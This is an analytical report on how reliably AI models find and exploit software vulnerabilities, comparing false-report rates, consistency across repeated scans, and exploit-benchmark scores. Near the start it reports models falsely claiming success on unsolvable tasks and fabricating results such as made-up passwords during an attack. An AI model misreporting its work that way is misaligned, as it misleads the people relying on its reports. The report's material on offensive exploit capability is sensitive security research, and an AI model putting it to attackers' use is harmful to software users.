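| Answering factual questions from memory | 39% of its answers |
| Looking in a long document for a figure that isn't there | 1.9% of attempts |
| Reporting security flaws in Conduit | 6.5% of its reports |
| Attempting a task with no solution | 29% of attempts |

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a test with 204 questions, asks models to find evidence for a measure that a long document never mentions, and measures how often they make it up. By August 2026, GPT-5.5 did so 1.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 18.6% of the time.

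GPT-5.5 makes up answers when it has to rely on memory, but rarely does so when it can read the answer or see that there is none. When it searches for flaws, it can read the code, which is probably the main reason its flaw reports are so much better than its factual answers. This explanation also fits the effect of web search in *HalluHard*.

A model searching for flaws can also leave out doubtful functions, because it doesn't have to give a verdict on each one, and these omissions don't lower its precision. On a factual test, it has to decline each doubtful question explicitly, which GPT-5.5 seldom does.

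Validators surely helped XBOW, but they can't explain the 6.5% in the Conduit study. There, the model rechecked its own reports, and nothing else filtered them before the researchers counted them.

The 29% is the rate of false claims of success mentioned earlier. Of the behaviors measured in the four tasks, this is the closest to what Claude did to the GTG-1002 attackers. Neither AA-Omniscience nor the precision of flaw reports measures fabricated results like the passwords Claude made up. Attacks regularly create situations where a model has failed and could falsely claim success, because it can't find a way into many systems. GPT-5.5's good record on flaw reports therefore gives an attacker little assurance that a login it reports as successful really worked.

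### The same harness with newer models

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested every model on the same version of one program, with the same harness, validators and judge, so their results can show whether newer models make fewer false reports under those conditions.

| Older and newer model | False share of security reports | Real security flaws per run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April and August releases | 26.3% → 5.5% | 69 → 50 |
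| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 | 28.4% → 15.0% | 71.5 → 121 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 | 22.9% → 13.9% | 77 → 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 | 20.3% → 15.8% | 65 → 76.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.5% → 5.9% | 86.5 → 95 |

The newer model had a lower share of false reports in all five pairs, and in four of them it also found more real flaws. This is the best evidence that the models themselves have improved, since a model that had only become more cautious would have found fewer real flaws. The smaller differences may be chance, because each model was run only twice and results varied considerably between runs. Progress was also uneven, as Claude Opus 4.8, which came between the two Claude models in the table, had a lower share of false reports (12.0%) than its successor.

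DeepSeek V4 Pro is the exception, and it is also the model behind the 94.5%. The April release made about 94 security reports per run, of which 25 were false. The August release made about 53, of which three were false, but it also found 19 fewer real flaws per run. The model had become better at distinguishing real flaws from false ones, because dropping reports at random would have left the false share at 26%. Both releases found 32 flaws that the review classed as critical or high, so the drop was entirely in less serious flaws.

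Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested the effect of the instructions by giving four models a minimal prompt, containing only a request to look for vulnerabilities in a file. DeepSec's usual prompt adds a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false reports.

| Model | False share with minimal prompt | With full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Composer-2.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.3% | 20.8% |
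| GLM-5.1 | 13.3% | 28.4% |

The full prompt helped three of the models. It made GLM-5.1 find more than twice as many real flaws, but its false reports grew even faster. On this program at least, precision depended more on the choice of model than on the prompt. The best and worst models were about 22 percentage points apart with either prompt, and switching prompts changed no model's precision by that much.

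This is about as close as the study comes to testing a model without a harness, but it's not very close, because even with the minimal prompt the text search still chose the files, and the model had tools for exploring the code and reviewed its own reports afterwards.

That last step is a rather poor filter. Across the 24 combinations, the models rejected 1,232 of their own reports. The researchers reviewed these and found that 541 were false, 680 were true and 11 were uncertain. Many of the true ones repeated a flaw that the same model had reported elsewhere, so rejecting them lost nothing. But the rejections removed 455 flaws altogether, about one for every nine that the models kept. On a rough estimate, restoring every rejected report would have lowered average precision by less than ten percentage points, so most of the precision was there before the models checked themselves.

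## Whether models find the same flaw every time, and which types they miss

By 2026, most of the flaws that good models reported were real. But a model can still miss many flaws, and it can report different ones when it is run on the same code again. To measure both problems, researchers have to run a model many times on software with known flaws.

### One known flaw, 100 attempts

In 2025, Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw he had already found by hand, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it which type of flaw to look for, and ran the same request 100 times. The model had no tools and couldn't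 run anything.

o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, saw no flaw in 66 and reported a false one in 28. These figures add up to 102, so a run or two probably appears under two headings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw 3 times in 100, and Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan calls o3's result a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but chance could easily produce a gap between 3 and 8.

He then supplied about 12,000 lines, covering every command that ksmbd handles, and o3 found the flaw once in 100 runs. At a rate of 8%, it takes 36 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and at 1% it takes 299. But a single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which could be anywhere from far below 1% to about 5%.

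In the other runs on the longer code, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. From the new flaw, he realised that his own repair for the first one was inadequate. He went back to o3's earlier reports and found that some proposed the same inadequate repair, while others explained why it would fail. o3's analysis of the flaw therefore varied even among the runs that found it.

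Heelan's test no longer shows what models can do, because o3 is several generations old. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited 948 distinct flaws in the same kernel. But that total doesn't show how often a single run finds a given flaw, which Heelan measured.

### 400 attacks on one target

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) repeated whole attacks instead of code searches. The target was a honeypot, a decoy machine for attackers, with three vulnerable services: a practice web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. Four models each attacked it 100 times, with the same instructions and at most 25 steps per run. All four were old or small when Erdem ran the test in March 2026.

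| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Two | One | None | Why the other runs fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Gave up early (8), ran out of steps (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 | Service errors (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 | Ran out of steps (23), declared the attack finished too soon (21) |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 | Declared the attack finished too soon (52), gave up early (20), ran out of steps (3) |

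Claude's 39 failures happened because Anthropic's servers were short of capacity that night and the harness didn't retry rejected requests. Erdem had counted these errors as safety refusals in an earlier draft, but a check of the full logs revealed the mistake. The errors affected 42 runs, three of which still succeeded. In the other 58 runs, Claude broke into all three services every time. By that measure it was the most consistent of the four models, although 58 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

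Claude also ran at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Erdem set it to 0.3 for the other models but accidentally left Claude at its default of 1.0. That should have made Claude more erratic, so it can't explain the 58 successes. The set-up probably helped all four models, because the instructions listed the phases of the attack and the harness prompted models to move on when they got stuck. The flaws were also deliberately simple, so the rates don't show how well the models would do against well-defended targets.

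GPT-4o-mini went through the phases of the attack in 98 different orders in 100 runs. It broke into all three services only 56 times, but it got into at least one every time. Gemini broke into all three much more often, but in 8 runs it got into none. An attacker who needed only one way into this machine would have been better off with GPT-4o-mini.

### Flaws in what the code does, and flaws in what it leaves out

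How often a model succeeds also depends on the type of flaw. In an SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a website ends up inside a database command, which lets the visitor change the command. A reader can find this flaw by following the text through the code from the form to the command. A use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already given back, is also visible in the code, since no program should do this.

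The missing access check on the invoice website breaks a rule specific to that business. The code fetches and displays an invoice, and the same code would be correct on a site that publishes price lists. Security specialists call this flaw an IDOR ("insecure direct object reference"), which lets someone get another person's record by changing the number in a request. Security Boulevard's *Are There IDORs Lurking in Your Code?* (2026) explains that conventional scanners, which trace data through a program, don't flag the flaw because it lies in what the code doesn't do.

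A model can sometimes infer the rule from the rest of the program. If nine functions check who owns a record before showing it and a tenth doesn't, the tenth is suspicious. But a model will report a flaw that isn't there if the check is somewhere the model hasn't looked, such as in code that inspects every request before it reaches these functions.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) seems to contradict the resulting expectation that models do better on injection than on missing checks. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, had the two programming agents search 11 open-source web applications, then reviewed all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4 and Codex on o4-mini.

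| Type of flaw | Claude Code: real findings | Codex: real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check (IDOR) | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Hostile script in a web page | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (path traversal) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server that sends requests for an attacker | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Way around the login | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
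| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |

Claude Code's precision was highest for missing ownership checks and lowest for SQL injection. Semgrep concluded that the agents grasp context but lose track of data as it passes through several files and functions. That conclusion suits Semgrep, whose own software tracks data. The evidence for it is also thin, because 10 of Claude Code's 13 correct reports of missing checks came from a single application, where it made no false ones. In the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 such reports were correct (6%), about the same precision as for SQL injection.

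How far apart the relevant pieces of code are probably matters more than the type of flaw. Semgrep's follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, sorted missing checks by where the authorization logic was. According to Plushcap's summary, the agents reported 15 real flaws and 93 false ones. They did best when the logic was absent or in a single function or file, and struggled when it was spread over several files or in a separate layer. They struggled with SQL injections for a similar reason, and o3 also did worse when it had more code to read.

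### Missing access checks in 2026

Semgrep has gone on testing models on missing ownership checks, using four codebases in which people have confirmed 144 real ones. Semgrep ranks models by a score called F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that does badly on either gets a low score. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that in June the best model without Semgrep's harness was the open-weight GLM-5.2, with 39%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 37%. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in an ordinary harness and 61% in Semgrep's. Semgrep's harness lists the places where a request can enter an application and sends the model to each one.

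Newer models had passed the June leaders by August. The figures below come from Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026).

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
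| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

Most of the flaws these models report are real, but the models miss many more than they find. DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest precision in the table and finds one flaw in 15. Mythos's low position is hard to interpret because it ran only in Anthropic's own security harness, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and because Semgrep scored it with a language model but used a fixed matching rule for the others. The choice of harness can greatly affect results, as GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses.

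The scores also vary from one test to the next. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), published 11 days earlier, had given Opus 5 a recall of 58.8% and an F1 of 65.6%. GLM-5.2 fell from 39% in June to 26.8% in August. Scoring may explain part of the change, since Semgrep says its choice of matching rule affected the results. But Semgrep also says this kind of search is noisy from run to run on any model, and it described its June results as "one task, one dataset, one run". Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

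### Nineteen flaws that no model found

To measure how much results vary between scans, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) had five models each scan the hardest of the codebases five times. That codebase has 27 known missing checks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Semgrep published. Stability amounts to the chance that any one scan finds a flaw that the model found at least once.

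| Model | Different flaws found in five scans | Average per scan | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 7 | 4.4 | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Every model found about four flaws per scan. GPT-5.5 found the same four each time, so its last four scans added nothing. Kimi K2.7 found different flaws from scan to scan, seven in total, so a second scan was worth running. Together, the five models found eight flaws, only one more than Kimi alone, and missed the other 19 in all 25 scans.

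Repeat runs usually turn up more than this. In Semgrep's 2025 study, three identical runs on one application gave 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* advises running its open-source scanning agents more than once, perhaps with a different model, because a second run can produce entirely different results. On this codebase, a different model would hardly have helped, because the models missed the same flaws.

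Semgrep's researchers read the code wherever the models had missed a flaw. About half of these flaws were deep, meaning the missing check could have been at several points along the path of a request. The rest were simple. The models had found every missing check in the code for downloading files, but missed the same mistake in code that handles documents, prompts and tools. Insecure file downloads are the standard example in tutorials, so Semgrep believes the models learned that example rather than the general principle.

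One of Semgrep's own tests appears to count against this. When the researchers gave the variables meaningless names, the models still found 78% to 100% of the flaws they had found before. But in Semgrep's published example, the renamed code still calls a function with "get_file" in its name, so a model could tell that the code handles files. The models also stopped reporting a flaw after Semgrep repaired it, which suggests they judge code well once they look at it.

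Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* similarly argues that models are good at judging an entry point but bad at choosing where to look, and can miss up to 90% of entry points. Semgrep built its harness to address that problem, but on the hardest codebase the harness found only two of the 19 missed flaws. The company concluded in July that a smarter model isn't what's needed. Its August results weaken that conclusion, because Opus 5 found more than two and a half times as many missing checks as Opus 4.8 across all four codebases. The results don't show whether Opus 5 found any of the 19 flaws.

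Models also often fail to find flaws other than missing checks. In five scans of the same codebase, GLM-5.2 found 22% of the missing checks but only 5.6% of the flaws that let an attacker make the server send requests. *Security Benchmark*, from Appen, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, reports that the best of 21 models missed nearly 40% of 141 verified flaws.

### Findings that come back

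Real findings tend to recur across scans more than doubtful ones. Snyk (2026) had five configurations of Claude search ten small JavaScript projects five times each, then compared their reports with 44 findings from the code scanner it sells. The comparison measures agreement with that scanner, which may have missed flaws or reported false ones.

| | Findings that matched Snyk's scanner | Other findings |
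|---|---|---|
| Different findings, all models | 158 | 161 |
| Appeared in all five scans | 134 | 22 |
| Appeared in only one scan | At most 24 | 80 |

The scanner's results matched 86% of the findings that appeared in all five scans, but less than a quarter of those that appeared only once. Somebody without a validator could therefore sort the reports fairly well by scanning again and keeping the findings that reappear. The true difference is probably smaller, because Snyk counted a match whenever a model named the right type of flaw, even if it pointed to the wrong line.

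Repeating a scan doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. One project contained a function that builds a database command but only prints it, so SQL injection is impossible there. All 25 of the models' scans reported one anyway. In another project, all 25 reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed, and Snyk thinks the models were probably right.

The models found familiar injection flaws and passwords left in the code most reliably. They did worse on missing limits on resource use and on path traversal flaws that occurred in several places, of which they tended to report only one or two. On the largest project, Opus 4.6 at high effort gave the same results in all five scans, missing every path traversal flaw. The injection flaws were in small programs, so these results are compatible with Semgrep's finding that agents lost track of injected text in large ones.

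### Whether inconsistency shrinks as models improve

Suppose a model finds a certain flaw with probability p each time it scans the code. It misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Statisticians call the first part squared bias and the second variance. Bias is the error that remains no matter how often the scan is repeated, and variance comes from differences between scans. If p is 0, the error is all bias. At p = 0.5, each part is 0.25. At p = 0.95, the model misses one time in 20, and nearly all of that error is variance. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score contains the same variance term, p(1 − p), since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p).

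A model that steadily improves at finding one flaw therefore becomes less consistent before it becomes more consistent. Sonnet 3.5 never found the ksmbd flaw, so its results were perfectly consistent. o3 found it 8% of the time, which made it less consistent but more useful. GPT-5.5 overlooked 23 missing checks in every scan. Those errors were all bias rather than random variation, so more scans probably would not have helped much.

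At the other extreme, models almost always get some questions right. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a test of 544 elementary text and image prompts in November 2026. In one, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test measures whether a model can answer each question and slight variations of it correctly every time.

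Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering correctly on every attempt for 92.4% of the question groups. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The best models can therefore answer nearly all of these questions, and their remaining failures come almost entirely from inconsistency. Google writes that leading models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months, so inconsistency on easy questions seems to be shrinking.

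Evidence from searches for flaws is mixed. In Semgrep's repeated scans, the closed models were more consistent than the open-weight ones but found fewer distinct flaws, so they may have been consistent because they reported only the obvious ones. In Snyk's test, Opus 4.6 repeated 96% to 100% of its matched findings in all five scans. The newer Opus 4.7, at maximum effort, repeated only 74%, although it found slightly more of the reference flaws on average.

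Both results make sense if better models are still inconsistent, but on harder flaws. A new model would then reliably find flaws that its predecessor found only occasionally, and would sometimes find ones that its predecessor always missed. Repeating Heelan's 100 runs with a current model, on the old flaw and on some harder ones, would test this.

### One hit, or all of them

The variance term p(1 − p) is also the chance that an attacker's scan finds a flaw that a defender's scan with the same model missed. The attacker gains nothing if the model never finds the flaw, or if it always does, because the defender will already have repaired it. The attacker gains most if the model finds the flaw half of the time.

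Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a model finds each with probability 0.3 per scan, independently of the others. A single scan gives an attacker at least one flaw 97% of the time, but gives a defender all ten only about six times in a million. If the defender repairs everything one scan finds, an attacker who then scans the original code once with the same model still has a 91% chance of finding a flaw the defender missed.

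| Defender's scans | Chance that the defender finds all ten | Chance that one scan by an attacker finds a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | 91% |
| 13 | 91% | 3% |

Thirteen scans nearly close the gap, and an attacker who also scans 13 times has only a 9% chance. Semgrep paid $22 to run Opus 5 on its benchmark, and 13 runs at that price would cost less than $300. An inconsistent model therefore gives attackers a large advantage over defenders who scan once, but a small one over defenders who can afford to scan repeatedly. Defenders still have to repair every flaw, however, while an attacker can stop at the first one that works.

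More scans also mean more false reports. Heelan's shorter test produced three or four false reports for each real one. An attacker with a private copy of the software can test them all. Defenders have a further problem, according to Semgrep, because software for tracking flaws often marks a flaw as repaired when it disappears from a scan. If the model overlooks a flaw once, the tracking software closes its record, then opens a new one when the next scan finds the same flaw.

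This arithmetic doesn't help with flaws that the model never finds, like the 19 in Semgrep's hardest codebase. An attacker using the same model would miss them too, but an attacker with a human expert or a newer model might find them. A defender therefore has to scan again whenever a better model comes out, including code where the old model has stopped finding flaws.

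## What exploit benchmarks measure and where scores stand

After finding a flaw, a model still has to build an exploit for it. Benchmarks measure how often models succeed at this by giving them all the same tasks under the same rules, but results from different benchmarks can look contradictory. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 72%, 51%, 17% and 14% on four tests of exploit writing. The 51% and 14% scores came from the same 41 flaws.

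All four figures are probably accurate. The tests differ in what counts as success, how many attempts a model gets, and how much information it is given before it starts.

### Breaking into a web application

Most exploit benchmarks test models on one-day flaws, because the testers need to know the right answer. In 2024 researchers tried GPT-4 on a small set of these flaws. It exploited most of them when given the public description, and hardly any when it had to find the flaw itself. GPT-4 is now many generations old, but a one-day score is still a poor guide to how well a model can exploit zero-days.

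CVE-Bench, from 2025, tests agents on critical flaws in real web applications. Lee and Brumley report that the best agents could exploit up to 13% of them. That figure is surely out of date, because models have improved a great deal on every other test of this kind. Lee and Brumley also say that an attack on a web application is essentially a single step, since the agent either gets the data or doesn't. A failure therefore doesn't show how close the agent came.

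In 2026, the security firm Forescout tested 50 models and found that half could produce working exploits on their own, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A year earlier, 93% of models had failed its exploit tasks. These figures are shares of models rather than of flaws, so they show that more models can write exploits but not how often those models succeed.

### Triggering a known flaw

CyberGym, another benchmark from 2025, covers more flaws (1,507 known ones from 188 projects) but requires less of the model. The model gets the code and a description of the flaw, and it has to produce a proof of concept rather than an exploit. The proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw, which usually means crashing the program.

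Lee and Brumley put the early top score at 20%, and by August 2026 it was above 80%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives results from Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3: 84.5% for its own model, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,507 tasks, chance can easily move a score by a percentage point, so the three models are tied.

Models have therefore become good at triggering flaws that somebody has described to them. But a test on which the leading models all score about 84% can't show which is better at the harder steps that follow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to their maximum score, so the two models looked similar even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

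### Running the attacker's own code

The difference is clear on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They left V8's usual protections on and gave each model three runs per flaw. Each run allowed up to 300 turns, with one round of thinking and one use of a tool per turn. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached a given tier in at least one run.

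| Model | Triggers the flaw | Some control inside the walled-off memory | Control outside it | Runs the attacker's code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

In the benchmark's first result column, Mythos Preview scores about a third higher than GPT-5.5. In the last, Mythos Preview is credited with 18 flaws and every other model with none. GPT-5.5 did get its own code to run on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as the harness. By late May, the public leaderboard credited GPT-5.5 with two.

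The leaderboard also averages the number of capabilities, out of 16, that a model shows per flaw. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives Mythos Preview 9.90 and GPT-5.5 5.51. The 9.90 comes from a variant of the test with "nudges". These are automatic messages from the test harness, although The Decoder describes them as human hints. The harness prompts the model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to wrap up when three-quarters of the turns are gone, and to continue if it stops early. Without nudges, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55, only slightly lower.

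Press reports usually say that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this total combines the runs with and without nudges. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 18 flaws without nudges and 16 with them, and the two sets only partly overlapped. The total of 21 therefore reflects up to six attempts per flaw.

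In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026), Brumley said that Mythos can exploit a one-day flaw in Chrome "about 50% of the time". That figure is right as the share of flaws exploited but too high as the share of runs that succeeded. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited without nudges, the median was two successful runs out of three, so between 24% and 36% of all its runs without nudges succeeded.

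### A reliable exploit from an unreliable model

A model that fails in two runs out of three can still produce an exploit that nearly always works. ExploitBench tests each submission in three rounds, with the memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed, so an exploit that depends on luck usually fails.

Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw whose publicly known exploits all worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that was nearly certain to work. Lee had once discussed Mythos Preview's approach with the person who wrote the original exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues add that buyers pay for this reliability because an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit.

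An attacker can discard the model's failed runs in private, so the attack's success depends on how consistently the exploit itself works.

Lee and Brumley tested the exploits only on the exact version of V8 that the model had worked with. They didn't test whether an exploit would still work if the attacker was unsure of the victim's version, or whether it could get past security software. They warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

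The type of flaw also mattered for the weaker models. Some of the 41 flaws are type confusions, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Several public models gained some control from type confusions in the part of V8 that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. None gained any from flaws in V8's compiler, which translates JavaScript while it runs, because those flaws depend on the order and timing of many steps. The type hardly mattered for Mythos Preview, whose 18 successes included both kinds. But Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the results don't necessarily carry over to web applications.

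### More targets, and more than one way in

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, tests the same skill on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Several of its authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The model receives the code and a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. It has two hours to gain unauthorized access and use it to fetch a secret. The standard version turns off most protections.

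A model doesn't earn a point just for obtaining the secret. A second model checks whether the attempt used the intended flaw or another one. Cheng and colleagues report both counts.

| Model | Secrets fetched through the intended flaw | Secrets fetched by any route |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17%) | 226 (25%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (2%) | 36 (4%) |

More than half of Opus 4.6's successes and almost a third of Mythos Preview's used a different flaw from the one the model was supposed to exploit. As in OpenAI's Linux kernel run, these successes are errors only for the testers, since an attacker would count all 226.

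Anthropic's own Firefox test produced the highest of Mythos Preview's four scores. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial copy of part of Anthropic's report on the model, describes the set-up. The testers sorted crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into 50 categories, then ran each model five times per category, for 250 trials per model. To succeed, a model had to read a secret file and copy it to another folder. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials (72.4%) and Opus 4.6 in two (0.8%).

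This is the clearest evidence of a jump between two successive models, since both attempted the same tasks. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into Firefox 72% of the time, because the model attacked the engine without the browser's process sandbox, which normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The task also ends when the secret is in the other folder, whichever flaw the model used, so the 181 successes may rest on far fewer than 50 different flaws.

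A later test used the complete browser. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, published it in October 2026, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises it. Mozilla publishes the code for its fixes some days before users receive them. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that were public when each version of Firefox came out, and asked it for a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited. The model had up to 48 hours for each version and succeeded on all six released between 17 September and 26 October. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

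GLM-5.3's success against all six Firefox versions is impressive, but they were not six independent tests. The published repairs weren't enough for an attack, because Firefox's other protections still held. On the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 got past those protections with a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and early trials, and about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, all of which failed.

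Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working Chrome exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and $20.40. It also took 20 minutes of a person's attention, so the demonstration doesn't show that the model could have succeeded without help.

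### How 14% of attempts can cover most of the flaws

Mythos Preview's lowest score, 14%, comes from Anthropic's comparison of the model with GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that an openly available model could now build complete exploits on its own. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, and Mythos Preview in 56, or 14%. A difference of six successes could easily be chance.

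If Anthropic spread the attempts evenly, it made ten on each of the 41 flaws. The expected share of flaws that the model exploits at least once is then the average pass@10 across the flaws. That share can be far higher than the success rate per attempt, and the gap depends on how the successes are distributed among the flaws.

| How 56 successes in 410 attempts could come about | Flaws exploited at least once |
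|---|---|
| The model almost always exploits 6 flaws and never the other 35 | 6 (15%) |
| It exploits 20 flaws in 28% of attempts and never the other 21 | About 19 (47%) |
| It exploits every flaw in 14% of attempts | About 32 (77%) |

A model that succeeds in 14% of attempts could be one that exploits very few flaws but does so reliably, or one that can exploit most flaws after repeated tries. The first would be more useful inside a guarded network, and the second for building up a stock of exploits in private. To distinguish between them, a benchmark has to report both the success rate per attempt and the share of flaws the model exploited at least once.

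ExploitBench's original results suggest something like the middle row, since Mythos Preview repeated most of its successes but never exploited about half of the flaws. At least 24% of its runs succeeded in May, compared with 14% in the later comparison, which probably used a different budget or harness. The two rates therefore shouldn't be charted together as evidence that the model became worse.

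The comparison shows how quickly open-weight models have caught up. In May, GLM-5.1 gained some control on three flaws and complete control on none. By September, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview under the same conditions, though it is unclear exactly what those conditions were. On another Anthropic test, which measures how often a model takes over a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them.

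### Flaws that turn out not to matter

In every benchmark so far, each task contains a real flaw, so a model that claimed it could exploit everything would never be wrong. Real software is different. Most programs include dozens of libraries written by other people, and when somebody finds a flaw in a library, automatic scanners warn every project that uses it, even though many of those projects never call the faulty part.

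*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell if a known flaw in a library affects a program that uses it. Its 75 cases come from popular projects in Python, Java and Go. In each case, the agent gets a complete program and the flaw's official number, and has to look up the flaw and read the program to decide. Security specialists spent about half an hour on each case to establish the right answer, and a second person reviewed their verdicts. Only 22 of the programs were affected. The other 53 are negative cases, which nearly all exploit benchmarks lack.

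| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms, out of 53 | Affected programs missed, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 72.7% | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 87.9% | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.4% | 75.8% | 8 | 5 |

The last two columns are approximate counts per run, calculated from averages over three runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are about equally accurate overall, at 89% and 88%. GPT-5.5 seldom raises a false alarm but misses more than a quarter of the affected programs. Opus 4.6 misses few of them but raises three times as many false alarms as GPT-5.5. An attacker who wanted to avoid wasted attempts would therefore choose GPT-5.5, and a defender worried about missing a flaw would choose Opus 4.6.

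Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because a program that always answered "not affected" would be right in 71% of cases. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 73%, so they did little or no better than that program.

Shi and colleagues also asked the agents to give a reason whenever they judged a program unaffected. In 38 of the 53 cases, the program never reaches the faulty code. In others, its settings or environment prevent the attack. Only GPT-5.5 scored above 70% on reasons, with rare reasons weighted the same as common ones. Agents therefore sometimes judged a program correctly but gave the wrong reason, which a yes-or-no score would not have shown.

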